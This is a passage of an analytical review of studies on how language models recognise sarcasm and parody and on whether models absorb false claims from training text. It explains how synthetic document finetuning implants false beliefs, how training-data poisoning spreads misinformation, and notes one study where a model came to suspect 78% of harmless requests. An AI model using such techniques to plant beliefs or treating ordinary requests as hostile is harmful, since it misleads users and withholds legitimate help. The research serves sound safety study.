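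Nobody seems to have published FanChuan scores for current models, and tests on similar material are imperfect substitutes. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Detecting Satirical Code-Mixed Sentences*, Smădu, Buhnila and colleagues (2026) asked models to separate satirical from factual news sentences in Romanian mixed with another language. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3% macro-F1 and the older GPT-5 scored 61.1%, while a finetuned Gemma 4 31B scored 72.6%. But the models saw each sentence alone, with the names of people and places removed, so they lacked much of the information that would reveal the satire.

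*Evaluating Bias in Chinese Large Language Models across Tasks and Registers* (Zhou, 2026) comes closer to first-person parody. Zhou rewrote 300 statements in a style common on Chinese social media, in which the writer mocks a view by appearing to endorse it. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had to label each statement as toxic, discriminatory or suspected misinformation. Their error rate rose from 10.9% on the formal versions to 23.5% on the ironic ones. Kimi K3 was the exception, with an error rate of about 2.7% on both, though Zhou cannot rule out that it gave nearly the same labels regardless of style.

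Telling the four other models to judge the writer's real intention cut their error rate on ironic texts from 28.8% to 19.2%. A general reminder to be careful helped much less. The models could apparently interpret some of the irony that they missed without the instruction. The absolute error rates are uncertain, because the majority verdict of outside raters matched the study's labels on only 53% of a sample of ironic texts.

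On the questions that Hong and colleagues wrote, humans scored 90.8% and the models 68.7%. On questions that other models had drafted, GPT-5.5 scored 63.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.7%. The small Qwen 3.5 9B had the best score (81.4%), which suggests that the test measures something besides general ability. The models often identified a comment as ironic but got its target or the writer's stance wrong, much as LaMarre's conservative students did with Colbert. One commenter sneered at the news that a person with Down syndrome had become a lawyer, as political correctness gone too far. DeepSeek V4 Pro took this as praise for her achievement.

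## Sarcasm tests and what their labels measure

The FanChuan annotators judged which comments were parody without asking the people who wrote them. Research on sarcasm is older and has tried other ways of labeling text. *Exploring Author Context for Detecting Intended vs Perceived Sarcasm* (2019) calls a tweet intended sarcasm if its author meant it sarcastically, and perceived sarcasm if a reader takes it that way. Misattribution is partly an error about what authors meant, so a test labeled with readers' impressions can mark a model correct for repeating the readers' mistakes.

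### Reddit's "/s"

Many Reddit users end a sarcastic comment with "/s". Khodak, Saunshi and Vodrahalli (2017), in *A Large Self-Annotated Corpus for Sarcasm*, used this habit to build SARC, a collection of 533 million comments from 2009 to 2017, of which 1.34 million (0.25%) carry the tag. They kept a comment only if its author had used "/s" by the month it was posted, to exclude people who might not have known about the tag. They also dropped replies to sarcastic comments, because people often answer sarcasm with more sarcasm and leave out the tag.

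The "/s" tag is a reliable sign of sarcasm. Khodak and colleagues checked 500 tagged comments and found that the tag meant something other than sarcasm in only 1% of them. They also judged 2% of 500 untagged comments to be clearly sarcastic. Untagged comments outnumber tagged ones by about 400 to one, so if the 2% holds across the corpus, SARC contains more than 10 million untagged sarcastic comments, or about eight for every tagged one. This estimate rests on ten comments, and sampling error alone could put the ratio anywhere from roughly four to fourteen. A developer who deleted every comment ending in "/s" would therefore leave most of the sarcasm in place.

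People leave out the "/s" tag when they think their sarcasm is obvious, and Khodak and colleagues point out that this depends on the forum, the earlier comments and who is reading. Someone arguing with a familiar opponent hardly needs the tag. So "/s" tends to mark sarcasm that the commenter expected people to miss, and it is often absent from sarcasm that regulars would recognize but a stranger might not. Once a corpus like Dolma separates a comment from its thread, all readers lack the earlier comments that could have made the sarcasm clear.

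One version of the SARC test asks which of two replies to the same comment is sarcastic. A simple classifier that counted words and word pairs got 75.8% right, helped by giveaways such as "obviously", "clearly" and "shocked". Five people who could read the whole thread averaged 81.6%, and their majority vote reached 92%, perhaps because each knew about topics that the others did not. Sometimes even the whole thread doesn't give enough context. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult tasks for language models, reuses SARC but warns that many items make sense only with the image or article under discussion. It discards short items and those without a reply, keeping 679 of 64,666.

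### Hashtags checked by linguistics students

Van Hee, Lefever and Hoste (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 3*, began with 3,000 English tweets containing #irony, #sarcasm or #not. Three linguistics students, who spoke English as a second language, each labelled a third of them. They labelled 604 tweets (20%) as non-ironic, including those without enough context to be sure. The researchers then removed the hashtags and added 1,792 non-ironic tweets by the same users, making 4,792 in all, half of them ironic. On a sample of 100 tweets, the annotators agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.72 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

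For the final test set, Van Hee and colleagues removed tweets whose irony depended on missing context, which makes the test easier than detecting irony in real life. That left 784 tweets, 40% of them ironic. The best official entry among 43 teams scored an F1 of 70.5%, while labeling every tweet ironic would score about 57%.

The label "ironic" also covers more than saying one thing and meaning another. Of the 2,396 ironic tweets, 401 describe situational irony, such as internet problems at a session on event technology. The person who wrote that tweet meant it literally, so a model can label it correctly without detecting a hidden stance.

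### Authors asked about their own tweets

The most direct way to label sarcasm is to ask the author. For *iSarcasm*, Oprea and Magdy (2019) had Twitter users submit one sarcastic and three non-sarcastic tweets they had posted, explain the sarcasm, and reword the sarcastic tweet to say the same thing sincerely. A linguist rejected submissions with unclear explanations. The dataset has 777 sarcastic tweets and 3,707 others. None contains #sarcasm or a similar hashtag, so the usual method of searching for such hashtags would have missed all the sarcastic ones.

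| Test | Who decides | Size | Sarcastic or ironic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARC | The author, by adding "/s" | 533 million comments | 0.25% |
| SemEval-2018 Task 3 | Linguistics students, mostly checking tweets with irony hashtags | 4,792 tweets | 50% (40% in the test set) |
| iSarcasm | The author, in a survey | 4,484 tweets | 17% |

None of these shares estimates how common sarcasm is, so none can be used as a realistic value for *q*, the share of insincere posts in the cyclist calculation. SARC's share is too low because of the missing tags, Van Hee and colleagues chose theirs, and iSarcasm asked each person for one sarcastic tweet in four.

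### How often readers disagree with authors

Oprea and Magdy also had three outside annotators judge each tweet in iSarcasm's test set and took the majority view. The tweets' writers had meant 87 of the 459 sarcastically. The annotators recognised 61 of these and missed 26 (30%). They also flagged 50 sincere tweets as sarcastic, which was 45% of all the tweets they flagged. Their F1 score was 61.6%, and they often disagreed with each other (kappas of 0.36 to 0.39), even though the researchers had matched them by gender and country.

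The annotators misjudged 76 tweets, but their two kinds of error partly cancelled out, so they found sarcasm in 24% of the tweets, compared with 19% according to the people who wrote them. If sincere and sarcastic posts express different views, an opinion estimate based on such labels could be badly wrong even when the overall amount of sarcasm is about right.

A stranger would have little chance of recognizing some of the tweets as sarcastic. One thanks somebody for being "so entertaining" at a book signing in Edinburgh. The person who tweeted it explained that the writer at the signing had berated them in front of a large audience. Without knowing that, most people would read the tweet as sincere thanks from a fan.

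Removing a hashtag has a similar effect. When annotators read an older set of tweets with the sarcasm hashtags removed, they judged 58% of the tweets that had carried one to be sincere. Oprea and Magdy take this as evidence against using outside annotators, though some people may have used the hashtag as a word in a sentence ("#sarcasm annoys me!") rather than as a label.

Sarcasm detectors of the time did badly on iSarcasm. The best of the seven models tested scored 36.4%, though it had scored 87.4% on a dataset built from hashtags. Labeling every tweet sarcastic would have scored about 32%, and two of the seven models did no better than that.

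Labels from the people who wrote the tweets have weaknesses too. The writers chose the tweets themselves, sometimes years later, and may have picked jokes they were proud of. They are still the best available source on what they meant. Software has trouble even telling whose judgement a label reflects. *Reactive Supervision* (2020) trained a small network to separate intended from perceived sarcasm, and the network was right 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the intended examples were replies and most of the perceived ones were not, so the network may have relied on that difference.

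### SarcasmBench and step-by-step prompting

In *SarcasmBench*, Zhang, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared 11 large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, with eight smaller models. They used six datasets, including SemEval-2018 Task 3 and iSarcasmEval, whose labels also come from the people who wrote the texts. They asked the large models for labels with no examples, with a few labelled examples, and with examples that included step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 did best among the large models, but they concluded that large models generally did worse than smaller ones trained specifically on sarcasm.

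On iSarcasmEval, GPT-4 scored 52.3% with two examples and RoBERTa, a small trained model, scored 63.5%, but the two scores appear to have been calculated differently. The paper's stated metric is macro-F1, which averages over both classes. GPT-4's figures instead fit an F1 score for the sarcastic class alone, while RoBERTa's reported precision, recall and accuracy can't all describe that class in the same test set. GPT-4's macro-F1 would be about 69.5%, ahead of RoBERTa. Llama 3 8B found every sarcastic tweet in the set by labelling nearly everything sarcastic, and was right 13% of the time.

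Some of the errors that Zhang and colleagues list reflect problems with the labels more than with the models. All three models in their case study classified "I just love not hanging out with my boyfriend" as sarcastic. The official label was sincere, but many people would also have called it sarcastic.

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's average F1 fell from 68.4% to 64.7%, and that of the small open model Mistral 7B from 55.8% to 47.5%. Zhang and colleagues argue that people grasp sarcasm intuitively and as a whole, so breaking it into logical steps doesn't help. Later experiments suggest that the effect depends on the steps. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *RAM-SD* that GPT-4o averaged 67.8% macro-F1 with a plain prompt, 55.7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and 70.7% when the prompt told it to look for contradictions. Their own system, which retrieves labelled examples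 and divides the analysis among several specialised prompts, reached 77.7%.

Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, found a smaller effect with GPT-4.1-mini. The model averaged 73.0% when asked directly, compared with 71.3% for a finetuned BERT (an older small model). Three prompts that had it reason through cues or contradictions scored between 69.8% and 72.2%. The best result, 75.0%, came from having the model separately rate the literal meaning of a text, how people would normally view the situation, and the speaker's likely intention, then combining the ratings with a small classifier.

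Both winning systems used labelled data from the same kinds of source as the test, so part of their advantage may come from learning what counts as "sarcastic" in each dataset. All these experiments also used older models that were prompted to reason. The question is still open for the many current models that learn to reason during training.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

The best recent models detect sarcasm almost perfectly on at least one test. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) introduces ContentBench, which includes a set of posts with hard-to-detect sarcasm. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick detected the sarcasm in all of them, and GPT-5 Mini detected it in 99%. Newer and larger models have since replaced these, and there is little reason to think they would do worse.

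Some small models missed most of the sarcastic posts even though they did tolerably on the rest of the benchmark. GPT-5 Nano caught 4.6% of the sarcastic posts and had a macro-F1 score of 72% on the rest, while the older GPT-4o-mini caught 25.8% and scored 81%. Price doesn't explain the difference, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite caught every sarcastic post and cost $1.18 to label 50,000 posts, compared with $0.98 for GPT-5 Nano.

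These figures measure agreement with ContentBench's labels, not how well models recognize what real authors meant. Scores on iSarcasm would be better evidence of that, but there don't seem to be any for current models. Human readers scored only 61.6% on iSarcasm, partly because the tweets don't contain the necessary information. If a model scored 95%, there would be reason to suspect that the answers were in its training data, since the dataset has been public for years.

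Performance is also less certain outside standard English, as GPT-6 Astra's weak results on Romanian satire suggest. In *The Register Gap*, Achi (2026) tested three models on Nigerian public discourse, which mixes Standard English, Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin. Nearly all of the 30 items describe the situation. "You don try well well" is warm praise at a graduation, but sarcastic when a customer says it to a mechanic who has returned a car still faulty for the third time.

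Gemini 2.5 Flash judged irony correctly in 28 of 29 items and the speaker's intention in 26 of 30. It did worse (20 of 30) at stating whether the words alone sounded positive, negative or neutral, possibly because the situation influenced its answers. It identified the variety of English in only a third of the items. That could matter in practice, because a switch into Pidgin can itself signal sarcasm, but the written descriptions in this test may have made up for it. On a combined score that also covered emotion, risk and recommended responses, GPT-5 (67.8) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (65.4) scored below the less capable Flash (73.2).

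Achi wrote the items and set the labels alone, and one item is worth more than three percentage points, so the ranking could easily change with a larger set. Unlike most sarcasm tests, this one includes an item where the right answer is that nobody can tell. The item is "Dem don start again" with no context. *Small Wins Big* (2026), on sarcasm in mixed Hindi and English, used the more common format. It gave four open models one sentence at a time and allowed only the answers "Sarcastic" and "Non-Sarcastic".

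### Finding the meaning as well as the joke

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Drivel-ology*, tested interpretation more directly. They collected over 1,200 remarks, in six languages, that look like nonsense but make a point. One example is "I deeply admire Che Guevara's anti-capitalist spirit, so I bought all his merchandise", which mocks people whose activism is for show. The remark is also first-person parody, and a literal reader would think the writer sincerely held rather confused political views.

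Models had to choose the correct explanation of each remark from five options. DeepSeek-V3 got 86.8% right and the much smaller Llama 3 8B got 77.4%. They did less well at deciding whether a text belonged to this genre, scoring 81.7% and 57.8%. So Llama could usually pick out what a remark meant but was poor at recognising the type of remark. Multiple choice makes the task easier because the correct explanation is among the options. When the models had to write their own explanations, another model rated DeepSeek-V3's at 3.59 out of 5 on average and Llama's at 2.63.

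A harder version of the test added "none of the above" to the options. DeepSeek-V3 fell to 15.5% and GPT-4o-mini to 4.7%, while Qwen3 14B scored about 46%. Random guessing would give roughly 17%, so GPT-4o-mini must have systematically favored wrong answers, probably by choosing a plausible explanation over "none of the above". This weakness is not quite the same as failing to understand the joke. Wang and colleagues did not test GPT-5 or other stronger models because of the cost.

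### One tweet, three questions

One tweet in iSarcasm dismisses a video as fake. It calls the whole thing "a big conspiracy" and adds that "theyve been faking the moon landings for years".

The text is sarcastic, according to its author. The linguist classed it as satire, which Oprea and Magdy define as appearing to support someone while actually disagreeing with and mocking them.

*What does the writer believe?* The author's sincere version says that the video is real and that the moon landings happened. A model given only the sarcasm label might reach the same views by reversing each claim in the tweet, but this doesn't always work. The tweet also says that video can be faked, and reversing that gives the claim that nobody can fake a video, which the author doesn't say and presumably doesn't believe. The reader has to work out which claims are a pose and which are ordinary facts used to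 support it.

*What does the writer's group believe?* The tweet doesn't name a group, and its author imitates conspiracy theorists but apparently isn't one. Someone who took the tweet literally would be wrong about the author but right that moon-landing deniers say the landings were faked, because the parody is accurate on this point. Someone who spotted the joke would know not to count the author as a denier, but wouldn't know how many deniers would call this video a fake, or what other people of the author's age or country think about the moon landings. Finding that out takes a survey, or at least a good sample of sincere posts.

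The same applies to the parody post about a cyclist who thinks red lights are a form of oppression. Recognising the parody removes one bad piece of evidence about cyclists' views but doesn't supply any better evidence. A model could label the post correctly and still say that cyclists despise red lights when asked about them in the next conversation.

### Reading a joke and learning from one

All these tests give a trained model a text and a question about it. The question itself is a cue that the text may be insincere, and cues of this kind helped four of the models that labelled ironic Chinese statements. Pretraining includes no such question, and no step at which the model can disregard a passage as a joke.

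If a model internally represents a passage as sarcastic during training, it could tie what it learns from the passage to sarcastic contexts, leaving its sincere answers mostly unchanged. A correct label on a sarcasm test doesn't show that this happened, because the model takes the test after training. It may have been trained on much of the parody in its data when it was no better at recognizing sarcasm than GPT-5 Nano.

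Each prediction uses only the tokens before it, so even an explicit tag such as "/s" at the end of a comment cannot change how training treats the words of the joke. The tag can teach the model that such comments often end in "/s", which is useful for detection. To find out whether it also weakens the link between "As a cyclist" and contempt for red lights, researchers have to alter the training text and then ask the resulting model about cyclists without showing it any joke. Experiments with documents marked as false do something close to this.

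## Training on documents marked as false

A warning at the top of a document can affect how a model learns the words that follow, while a "/s" at the end of a comment comes too late to do so. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) put such warnings on thousands of documents containing false claims, trained a model on them, and checked whether it treated the claims as true. The model generally did, unless a claim was absurd.

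The experiments were meant to measure how well researchers can implant false beliefs in a model, which could be useful in safety research. Parody was not their subject, but they bear on whether a model that can recognise an unreliable text also discounts it while learning.

### How to implant a false claim

Synthetic document finetuning trains an existing model on documents that another model has written as if a false claim were true. In one example, the claim was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The process starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. A language model then lists kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, comes up with specific documents of those kinds, and writes and revises them.

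Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of these documents per claim, averaging about 500 tokens each. Training on the claim about baking cakes in very hot ovens therefore used roughly 20 million tokens. They also mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts, which made the model less likely to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations. Most of the experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open chat model from Meta.

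Each document also began with a short tag that carried no information. The tag made the model less likely to mention the claim unprompted, but did little to weaken the belief when someone asked about it. A label on satirical documents could conceivably have the same effect, so that a model rarely states a mock opinion unprompted but still gives it when asked.

The researchers implanted 24 false claims, usually one at a time, and sorted them into four classes by plausibility:

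- *After the knowledge cutoff.* These claims concern events later than the model's training data, so they contradict nothing it has learned. One is that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025.
- *Before the knowledge cutoff.* These contradict the training data but not general knowledge, such as the claim that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022.
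- *Subtle.* These are technical claims that sound right until someone looks closely. One is that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- *Egregious.* These conflict with basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

### Testing whether the model believes it

A model could repeat a claim without relying on it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured what they call belief depth, which has three parts. (In these experiments, "belief" means that the model behaves as if a claim were true. Whether it believes anything in a fuller sense is a separate question.)

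*Generality* is whether the model uses the claim when nobody has mentioned it. After the cake training, for example, the researchers asked for smart oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. *Robustness* is whether the model keeps the belief when challenged. In one test, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim for four turns. To examine the third part, *internal representations*, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell true statements from false ones using the network's internal activity, then applied them to the implanted claims.

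Synthetic document finetuning did well on most of these tests, except with egregious claims. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could point out the error when asked to criticise a text that contained it. When challenged, the model usually held to the more plausible beliefs and often tried to persuade its opponent of them. In a stricter test on a smaller model, probes trained specifically to detect implanted falsehoods missed all the claims about events after the cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

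The finetuned model might only have been pretending to believe the claims. To test this, Slocum and colleagues took a copy without the finetuning and told it in the prompt to pretend that the claims were true. This copy gave the false answers to direct questions but often abandoned them when told to scrutinise its reasoning, whereas the finetuned model mostly kept them.

Direct questions can also mislead because a model's answers to them may not match what it does in a task. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, report that models often recall an implanted fact when asked but don't use it while working on a task. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, found a similar gap in eight models they trained on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital at least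 95.8% of the time, but in a guessing game that depended on the same knowledge, their answers led to the false capital in only 3% to 21% of rounds. They also found the reverse, where a model still ranked the true capital first but its answers in the game had shifted towards the false one.

### Warnings at the top of the page

In the experiment with warnings, Slocum and colleagues began every synthetic document with a one-sentence warning that it was synthetic and that someone had inserted it into training data to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false claims and identified which parts were wrong.

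Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Yet when the researchers asked the model whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the warning and recognised that the documents were false. A more conspicuous label, which called each text "a fake document from Makebelievistan", worked no better.

Before training, Llama rated many of the documents without warnings as highly artificial, in some cases nearly as artificial as those with warnings, but it still learned from them. Slocum and colleagues also made versions of the documents that cited famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or nobody at all, and the model learned the claims about equally well from each. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but that edit changed much more of the text.

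Slocum and colleagues give two possible reasons why the warnings failed. During training, the model may not use its ability to spot falsehoods, or it may recognise that a claim is false and learn it anyway. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two.

The training objective suggests why either could happen. After the warning, the document still gives the temperature as 450°F, and training makes that continuation more probable. The model could restrict the change to documents that carry a warning, but this would barely reduce the training loss, because hardly any of the other training text gives an oven temperature. With an egregious claim, the model already has strong knowledge that contradicts it, which may be why the warning had an effect.

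The scoring could also hide a small benefit from the warnings. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false world or the true one, and the researchers dropped answers that didn't clearly fit either. If the warnings made the answers more hesitant without making them fit the true world, the scores would not show it.

### Telling the model to pretend

Slocum and colleagues found one change that did work. They replaced the documents with conversations in which an assistant answered a user based on the false claims. Above each conversation they put a system prompt that set out the claims, labelled them false, and instructed the assistant to pretend they were true. When they removed this prompt after training and asked the model ordinary questions about the claims, it no longer gave the false answers.

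The conversation format was not enough to produce this result. Conversations with only a warning still implanted all but the egregious claims. Nor was the instruction to pretend enough, since it worked much less well on top of documents:

| Training text | What came first | Egregious claims | More plausible claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | A warning, short or long | Belief weakened | Little or no change |
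| Conversations | A warning | Belief weakened | No change |
| Documents | The false claims and an instruction to pretend | Belief prevented | Belief weakened on a hard test |
| Conversations | The false claims and an instruction to pretend | Belief prevented | Belief prevented |

(The hard test gives the model full descriptions of the true and false worlds and asks which is more likely.)

Slocum and colleagues suggest that an instruction to pretend puts the model into a role, and that training then mostly changes the part of the model that plays the role, leaving its ordinary, truthful character alone. The experiment measured only the model's answers, so this explanation of what happens inside the network is a hypothesis.

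A more mundane explanation is that the system prompt already contained the false claims, so the model could predict the assistant's answers from the prompt, with less pressure to store anything. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) gives a similar explanation for why a model trained with a prompt asking for an unwanted trait may not show that trait later. The prompt brings the model's behaviour closer to the training text from the start, which leaves less pressure for a general change. The longer warning also summarised the false claims but barely helped, which counts against this explanation, although that test used documents rather than conversations. The missing comparison is a set of conversations that list the false claims without any instruction to pretend.

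In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt and otherwise behave normally. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on documents about thousands of false claims. A tag above each document stated the claim, with no instruction to pretend.

The researchers compared three learning rates (how far each training step moves the model's internal numbers), and all three taught the model to act on a false claim in the tag. At the lowest rate, the model was no more likely than before to accept the claim when the tag was absent. At the two higher rates, it accepted the claim without the tag as well. So a model can confine a falsehood to its context even if it isn't acting a part in any obvious sense, but this seems to depend on the learning rate. The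 full training mix also included ordinary questions without a tag, answered as the original model would have. These trained the model to keep its normal answers, which the documents with warnings did not.

After training, the model also tended to accept tagged claims that were not in the training data. On simple questions about such claims, the original model used the tagged fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The resulting beliefs were less robust than those from ordinary synthetic document finetuning, especially when a user pushed back. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn a general rule for treating text that follows a marker. Readers of satire follow the opposite rule and don't take the marked text as fact, and a model would need many examples to learn to do the same.

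### Learning which sources to trust

People learn to discount a source when it has a poor record, as well as when they are warned about it. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a language model does the same, using two invented sources with no reputation.

The researchers replaced the names of 4,000 famous people with random strings. A "definition" linked a string to a person, for example by stating that *xyz* is Cleopatra. Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model had no information in advance about which tag was reliable.

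The first stage of finetuning used definitions together with questions and answers about the same strings. The answers always matched definitions with the reliable tag (if *xyz* was Cleopatra, then *xyz* was a queen) and never matched those with the unreliable tag. The second stage used new definitions with the same two tags, but no questions or answers. The researchers then asked the model about the new strings. If it had learned nothing about the tags, it would do equally well on strings from both groups of definitions.

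The model did better on the definitions with the reliable tag. The two sets differed only in their tags, so the first stage of training must have changed how much the model learned from definitions with each tag in the second. The model therefore discounted definitions with the other tag, which the warnings had failed to make models do, though the researchers describe the differences as "small but significant". The effect became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters, and it weakened as the batch size (the number of examples used in each training step) grew.

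The discounting was also incomplete. In the first stage, the model learned some of the false definitions even though they contradicted the answers it was being trained on. It also recalled names given in definitions with a third, previously unseen tag better than names given in definitions with the reliable tag. The researchers could not explain this result, which disappeared when they combined the two stages. In a side experiment without the first stage, they used "is" and "is not" as the tags. The model did better on the "is" statements when asked for the person's name, but not when asked for details such as the country the person lived in.

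Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider two possible mechanisms. Training may move the model towards a state in which learning a reliable definition also improves its answers to related questions. Alternatively, the model may store definitions from the two sources in different places and learn to retrieve definitions from only one of them. They found some evidence for the first mechanism but no conclusive explanation, and they note that they used only toy data.

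Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, found a much larger effect in a different set-up. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 fictional chatbots. Each description named "TechNews" or "BusinessNews" as its source, and the two sources always disagreed. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included examples that showed which source was right. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots do.

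| How often TechNews had been right | How often the model gave TechNews's answer |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The two results may differ because GPT-3 had two competing descriptions of every chatbot and only had to favour one, while the smaller model had a single definition of each string and so had no alternative to a doubtful one. If so, source information will help most when the training data also contain a reliable account of the same subject. Sincere posts by cyclists might then correct what the model learns from the parodies, provided it can distinguish the two. The nearest real equivalent of these tags is the web address that Gao and colleagues placed in front of each pretraining document.

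### From false facts to parody

Half of the documents in Slocum and colleagues' training mix asserted the same claim. *Layer of Truth* (2025) tested lower shares of false statements, down to 10%, but its training text consisted entirely of statements about the facts under test. Parody, by contrast, is scattered across a collection of text that is mostly about other things.

It's unclear whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters more. In Slocum and colleagues' finetuning experiments, belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The web could easily contain that many parodies of a popular target, but five million tokens is less than a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. Finetuning also comes at the end of training, so no later training can overwrite its effects.

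Tian and Rizoiu used a smaller amount of false text and based it on real social media posts. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, police in New South Wales took legal action against 183 people, 24 of whom were charged over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Facebook posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Tian and Rizoiu added 100 passages based on these posts to a larger body of training text, where they made up 1.76% of the tokens. They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

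The models trained on the false posts asserted that there had been arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions and 1 of 36 after neutral text. The rate ranged from 2 of 12 answers in one training run to 8 of 12 in another. Often the models repeated the story without the false number. Similarly, a model trained on parody might lose the absurd details about red lights and oppression but retain the idea that cyclists have contempt for traffic law. Still, a 1.76% share is about 20,000 times what five million tokens would make up in Olmo 3's pretraining.

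Pretraining data also includes plenty of sincere text on the same subject, which the cake experiment lacked. Training on both kinds of text favors a model that distinguishes parodists from sincere writers, which should reduce the harm to groups that write a lot about themselves. This would help less in a discussion like BridePrice, where parodies may outnumber the sincere comments on the side they imitate.

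The results are less reassuring for plausible claims. The higher the probability a model assigned to a false claim before training, the more readily it learned the claim, and warnings made a clear difference only for absurd claims. Parodists usually start from something that people already say about the group. For example, people often complain that cyclists ignore red lights, and the complaint probably appears in sincere training text too. If the same is true of opinions, warnings would help least with mild parodies that repeat a common stereotype, which are also the hardest to recognise.

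But opinions may not behave like facts. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated factual claims and list not testing other kinds of belief, including normative ones, as a limitation. The nearest experiment on beliefs about people is in *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026). The researchers wrote four matched sets of documents about why people use AI assistants. In one set users mostly want to help others, in another they mostly want to exploit others, in a third they are pursuing legitimate goals of their own, and in the fourth they are just trying to get a task done. The researchers finetuned a separate copy of Qwen3-32B on each set of 12,358 training documents.

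Each copy came to endorse what its own documents said about users. The copy trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while the other copies did so for at most 2%. It also became less trusting of people in general. The copies still differed in their estimates of users' motives after a message told them that their training had included false information. Beliefs shifted even when the documents about exploitative users made up only 1% of the training tokens.

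So text about a group can change what a model expects of its members, and a later correction does not fully undo this. But these documents described the group from outside, as news reports and research papers do, and nothing marked them as insincere. A parodist writes as a member of the group and rarely states what the group believes. The model would have to infer the group's beliefs from many individual parodies, as it might from sincere posts.

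Most parody also lacks an explicit warning that it is false, and even those warnings had little effect. But obvious parody does show that its writer is pretending, and pretence protected the model in Slocum and colleagues' conversations. If a model processes obvious parody as a performance, it might likewise not adopt the views as its own. This may not hold during pretraining, for two reasons. The protection was much weaker for documents, which is the form that pretraining text takes. Llama had also learned to be a truthful assistant before the experiment began, so it had an ordinary character to return to when it stopped pretending, which a model in the middle of pretraining does not yet have.

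## First-person training and sarcastic characters inside models

The synthetic documents about cakes stated their claim outright, whereas a parodist usually leaves readers to infer the mocked belief. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn a belief from reactions alone, using beliefs that people hold about themselves.

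### From a few hundred reactions to a belief

The experiment is based on a theory from cognitive behavioural therapy. According to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck, a core belief such as "I am incapable" influences what rules a person lives by, what thoughts come to mind, how they cope, what they notice and remember, and how they explain events. Wu and colleagues chose three negative beliefs (being worthless, unlovable or incapable) and their opposites.

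GPT-4o wrote the training text. Given an everyday situation, such as a late bus, and a question like "What went through your mind?", it wrote a short first-person reply from the viewpoint of each of the six beliefs. The six sets, of about 343 replies each, therefore covered the same events and differed only in the belief they expressed. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the replies. The researchers then finetuned ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, making a separate version of each model for each belief.

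To test these versions, they used an inventory of 96 situations written by clinicians. Each situation comes with six possible replies, one per belief. Nine clinical raters who had not seen the key matched 79.5% of the replies to the intended belief, where guessing would give 16.7%. The models did not write any answers. Software measured how probable each reply was as the model's response, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. The score for a reply r in a context c is

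score(r | c) = (1/|r|) Σₜ log p(rₜ | c, r₁ … rₜ₋₁),

which is the average log probability of its tokens. Without the division by the reply's length, |r|, short replies would tend to win because they contain fewer tokens to predict.

The inventory covers eight levels of Beck's theory, but the training replies covered only one, immediate thoughts. Wu and colleagues focused on five of the untrained levels: core beliefs, rules for living, coping, attention and memory, and explanations of events. With six beliefs to choose from, the models chose any given one 16.7% of the time on average before training. After training, they chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, a rise of 14.4 to 23.9 percentage points depending on the model.

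The models shifted toward the specific belief they were trained on, not just toward a gloomier or more cheerful outlook. After training on a negative belief, about half of a model's negative choices expressed that exact belief, compared with a third if it had favoured all three negative beliefs equally. "Unlovable" was an exception, since training on it raised choices of "worthless" even more. Training on emotionally neutral replies did not reproduce the effect. The shift did not depend on giveaway sentences either, since it was still 17.4 points when the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B only on the half of the replies from which the belief was hardest to infer.

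Training also changed behaviour on unrelated tasks. On factual questions that both versions of Qwen3-8B could answer correctly, the "incapable" version assigned an average probability of 20.3% to the option "I don't know", compared with 3.6% for the "capable" version.

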